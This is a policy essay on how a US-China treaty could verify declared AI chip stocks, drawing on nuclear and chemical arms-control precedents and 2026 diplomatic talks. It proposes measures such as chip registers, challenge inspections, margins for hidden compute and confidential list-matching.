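A state that wants to use hidden chips usually has to keep them secret for months or years. Negotiators could choose terms that make the secret harder to keep, but most precedents come from states that were small or had just lost a war. The United States and China are great powers, and each can veto resolutions in the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA's Board referred North Korea.

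### Records kept before a treaty exists

Governments could start requiring chip designers, factories, resellers and large buyers now to record the serial number, buyer and delivery address of every AI chip, and to note each chip they scrap. South Africa offers a precedent, since the IAEA could reconstruct its past production of nuclear material because the country's Atomic Energy Corporation had saved its records. The cost should be modest, as companies already keep much of this information.

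Even a late start would help, because the stock is growing so quickly. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, and few chips retire, the share with full records when the treaty begins would be:

- After one year of record-keeping: 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60 per cent
- After two years: 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5² = 84 per cent
- After three years: 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5³ ≈ 94 per cent

A company could deposit a hash of its database with a foreign auditor every quarter to show that nobody has rewritten the records since. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single entry in the file changes the code. The auditor would learn nothing about the customers from the hash, but could check the database against it years later.

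A hash can't show that the original entries were true. South Africa's plant operators did not expect inspectors, whereas a government that expects a chip treaty can leave secret purchases out of its records from the start. For a great power, this measure is most useful for chips bought abroad, because the government doesn't control the seller's records.

### Sales data from supplier states

Under a second term, every state whose companies design, make or package AI chips would report those companies' sales to the treaty's technical body. States with an additional protocol already report exports of specialised nuclear equipment every three months. Libya's case supports the idea, because Libya knew that others could compare its account with the seller's.

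The comparison with Libya partly holds for the United States, whose companies rely on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It is weaker for China, which would be reporting on its own factories when it declared Huawei's output. American negotiators would object to that imbalance, and Chinese negotiators would object that most of the foreign data came from the United States and its partners. Reports from foreign suppliers of memory and factory equipment would reduce the imbalance but strengthen the Chinese objection. Companies would also worry about revealing their customers, although inspectors would not need to know prices.

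The reports should also cover transfers to allies. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before signing the treaty, so they were no longer its missiles to declare. A state could make the same argument about chips it had placed with a friendly government.

### A correction period without penalty

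A treaty could let states add missing chips during the first year without penalty, as long as inspectors had not already asked about them. South Africa's declared stock of HEU grew as staff measured old waste, and South Korea volunteered its laser experiments. Syria's repeated amendments show why the period needs an end and why it matters whether a state reports something before inspectors ask about it. A state that reports 600 chips at 30 universities in the fourth month is correcting its declaration, but reporting a hall of 20,000 chips a week after inspectors ask to see the building should count as a breach.

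Great powers need such a period more than South Africa did, because private owners hold most of their chips. Chinese owners of smuggled chips would be unlikely to come forward unless both governments promised not to punish them. The United States would have to tolerate chips exported in breach of its laws, and critics would call this an amnesty for smugglers. The arrangement would probably still be worth accepting, because inspectors can monitor a smuggled chip once it is on the register.

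### Protection and rewards for informants

A treaty would have to offer informants and their families a safe place to live. Hussein Kamel, the defector from Iraq, returned home in February 1996, and members of his clan killed him within days. The treaty could also pay informants. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, so a $10 million reward would be small in comparison. Paying only after inspectors found the chips would discourage invented tips.

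Baker and colleagues propose narrow programmes in which staff report privately to verifiers instead of going public. The United States and China punish people who disclose state secrets, so each would have to legalise reporting an undeclared cluster to the treaty body. Neither would readily extend that right to its intelligence staff. They might accept a right to report only the location and number of chips. An engineer in China would probably still run a greater risk than one in the United States, so the measure is less even-handed than it looks.

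Inspectors could also question people at work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, and compares an unapproved training run there to a plane taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is reasonable for declared sites, but inspectors stationed at those sites would not see a training run on an undeclared cluster elsewhere.

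### Access at short notice

South Africa offered access to almost any site, and Iraq had to grant it after losing a war. Short notice matters even more for chips than for nuclear material, because chips leave so little behind. Suppose a site holds 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, and one team of movers takes half an hour to remove and load each server:

- Total work: 1,250 × 0.5 = 625 team-hours
- Time with 25 teams: 625 ÷ 25 = 25 hours

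A day's notice would be almost enough time to empty a site that size. Movers with a van could remove a 17-chip cluster in an afternoon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site. It must start recording the vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. Together, the notice and the wait for access can total five days, which would give a state far too long to remove chips unless somebody watched the exits from the moment of the request. Inspectors already living in the country could do this.

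A great power is unlikely to give inspectors access to every site. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and China would surely want the same right under a chip treaty. Negotiators could restrict such refusals to a short list of sites agreed in advance. Each side would also fear frivolous requests, which an annual quota could limit.

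### A trigger and a deadline for special inspections

The IAEA could request a special inspection when it found a state's information inadequate, but officials had to judge when to do so. A chip treaty could define the trigger. For example, inspectors might gain the right to visit when two independent sources named the same undeclared address, or when a state could not explain a gap of more than 5,000 H100-equivalents in its records. The second trigger would also need a limit on how many sites inspectors could visit, since a gap in the records does not show which sites to inspect.

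The decision to inspect should not depend on the inspected state's vote. Scher and colleagues would put their treaty under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If both had to approve each inspection, either could block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a request was still a serious accusation. An automatic trigger would make a request less like one state accusing another.

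North Korea's 1993 refusal shows that a deadline achieves little without a consequence. Baker and colleagues suggest treating non-cooperation as a procedural violation and presuming that it conceals a substantive one. A state could then no longer get the benefit of the doubt by keeping inspectors out, but the inspectors would still not know how many chips it had. A great power could also veto any UN penalty. The other side's most credible response would be to withhold benefits or suspend its own compliance, which could end the treaty.

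### Limits with a margin for undeclared chips

Negotiators could set the legal limit low enough that a state could not reach a dangerous level of training by adding its hidden chips. The margin has to cover the largest stock that inspectors might miss, for as long as they might miss it. Suppose experts consider training above 10^26 FLOP dangerous, and inspectors cannot rule out 5,000 hidden H100s running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation:

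- Hidden training: 5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP
- Safe legal limit: 10^26 − 6.3 × 10^25 = 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The subtraction is necessary because a state could train a model up to the legal limit on declared chips, then continue training it in secret on hidden chips. If inspectors could not rule out 8,000 hidden chips, training on those chips alone could reach 10^26 FLOP, so no legal limit would be low enough.

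May and colleagues suggested a similar allowance for North Korea, accepting a gap of about a quarter of the plutonium implied by the waste. For chips, the margin should be a fixed amount of computing capacity rather than a percentage, because even a small share of a great power's chips would make a large cluster.

Honest states would object that they were giving up legal training because others might cheat. They would also have to give up more each year if algorithms kept improving. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the dangerous level in this example would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP within a year, which is less than the 5,000 hidden chips could perform. The states would then have to find cheating sooner or search well enough to rule out a smaller stock.

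### Benefits released in stages

A state has a reason to keep cooperating if some of what it wants arrives only after inspectors gain confidence. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted work as possible benefits of joining. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on selling to whole countries. A treaty might combine these:

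1. When a state submits its list and lets inspectors count the chips, its companies can rent computing capacity in monitored data centres.
2. When sellers' records match the list within an agreed margin, it can import more chips for monitored sites.
3. After two years of searches with no unexplained signs of hidden chips, it gets wider relief from export controls.

The Agreed Framework put off the examination of North Korea's past nuclear activity while evidence deteriorated. The first benefits under a chip treaty should therefore depend on steps that preserve evidence, such as handing over records.

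It is less clear whether the same incentives would move a great power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, while China tried to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China needs American chips less each year, access to them becomes a weaker incentive. China also has something to offer in return, because the United States wants a steadier supply of rare earths, which China put under export controls in 2025.

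Rented computing capacity is a better reward than chips because the supplier can withdraw it. American policy was moving away from offering it in November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' use of overseas data centres.

### Military clusters, customers and fear of attack

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for very sensitive work. They call the resulting problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness a state needs to prove compliance may make it less secure. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their proposal. The secrets most at risk from a chip register are site locations and the names of cloud companies' customers.

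Comparing lists confidentially could protect much of this information. Baker and colleagues would prefer states to make declarations using technology that preserves confidentiality. One existing method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

Each party turns a serial number into an ordinary number by the same public rule. It raises that number to a secret power, divides by an agreed prime and keeps only the remainder. The parties then exchange results and each applies its own secret power to what it receives. With the prime 23, a serial number that becomes 5, and secret powers of 3 for the seller and 7 for the state:

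- Seller first: 5^3 leaves 10, and 10^7 leaves 14
- State first: 5^7 leaves 17, and 17^3 leaves 14

Both calculations give 14, so the parties know that the chip is on both lists. Real systems use very large primes, which make it impractical to work backwards to the serial numbers. If the seller's list had 500,000 chips and 488,000 matched, inspectors could ask about the other 12,000 without having seen the location of any chip.

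A state could cheat by listing a hidden chip as if it were in a declared building, so inspectors would still have to check some chips in person. To protect the other locations, the state could deposit a hash of every entry and reveal only the addresses of chips that inspectors picked at random. This would do little to hide the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, but it would keep most small sites secret.

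Inspectors would visit the chosen sites under managed access, which lets the host hide secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits a host to cover displays, log off computers, remove documents and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. Managed access suits chip counting because inspectors need to see the circuit boards and serial numbers but not what the chips are computing. Verifying how a state uses its chips is harder, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access for that.

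Military clusters are the hardest case. A host can grant access in name only, as North Korea did at Building 500. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit the chips without entering a command centre. If a government still refused access, negotiators could give each side a small allowance for closed sites and count all of it against the margin for hidden chips. Inspectors would have to limit that allowance from outside, for instance through the sites' power supply, or a government could legally use it to keep a reserve of chips for evading the treaty.

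### What researchers on both sides propose

According to a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The report's plan relies mainly on special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and on a data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential computations. Neither would reveal an undeclared cluster, so the five-year estimate does not mean that inspectors could confirm by then that a list is complete.

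On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that another country can check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the US and China could develop verification methods that both trust. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

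A chip register contains many claims such as "this building holds 2,048 H100s", which are much easier to check than the claim "we have no others". Joint research on how to check that a register is complete would be valuable because each government would distrust a method that only the other side had tested.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House statement used Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one used "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident.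 The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

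None of the AI commitments reported from these meetings covers chip inventories. Harack and colleagues rate sharing knowledge of AI risks as already verifiable, with political limits, and rules on AI-enabled weapons as only partly verifiable even after five years of work. By these ratings, the governments have agreed to some of the easiest commitments to verify, along with a military promise that is close to the hardest.

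A chip register would need much more political support than these talks have shown. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump took a similar position during the Shenzhen summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that even talks about safety are vulnerable to worries over access and verification.

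In the meantime, either government could take the more modest step of starting a domestic chip register, which doesn't require the other's permission. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from sharing safety tests and safeguards, and points out that China already requires companies to register and test models. That experience could help with a chip register.

### Who decides that a declaration is complete enough?

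At the IAEA, officials draw the broader conclusion and the Board decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with two members, the United States and China, each judging the other's declaration and its own. They would let more states join, and would support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. In practice, each government would decide for itself whether to trust the other.

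The technical body could still narrow the argument by reporting how large a stock it might have missed, without voting on whether that was acceptable. For example, it might report that it would probably have found any running cluster above 20,000 H100s but could not exclude smaller ones. Governments could then compare that figure with the treaty's margin. The report would not bind them, and the invasion of Iraq shows that a great power may act against inspectors' findings. For technology that could enforce a treaty as well as verify it, Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

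Confirmation that a declaration is complete may also take many years or never come. South Africa didn't receive it until the IAEA's statement for 2010, and Syria's chemical declaration is still unresolved after 13 years. A chip treaty should therefore apply its limits and inspections from the first day, hold back the later benefits, and review each year how many chips might still be hidden. If that number exceeded the margin, the states would have to search harder or lower the limit. Without an agreed procedure, either government could use the missing confirmation as an excuse to leave.

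The exit clause also matters. NPT members can leave with three months' notice, which is long enough for 100,000 hidden H100s to perform more than 10^26 FLOP. A chip treaty could require a year's notice and keep inspectors and monitoring equipment in place throughout. A government could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did, but it would be openly breaking the treaty.
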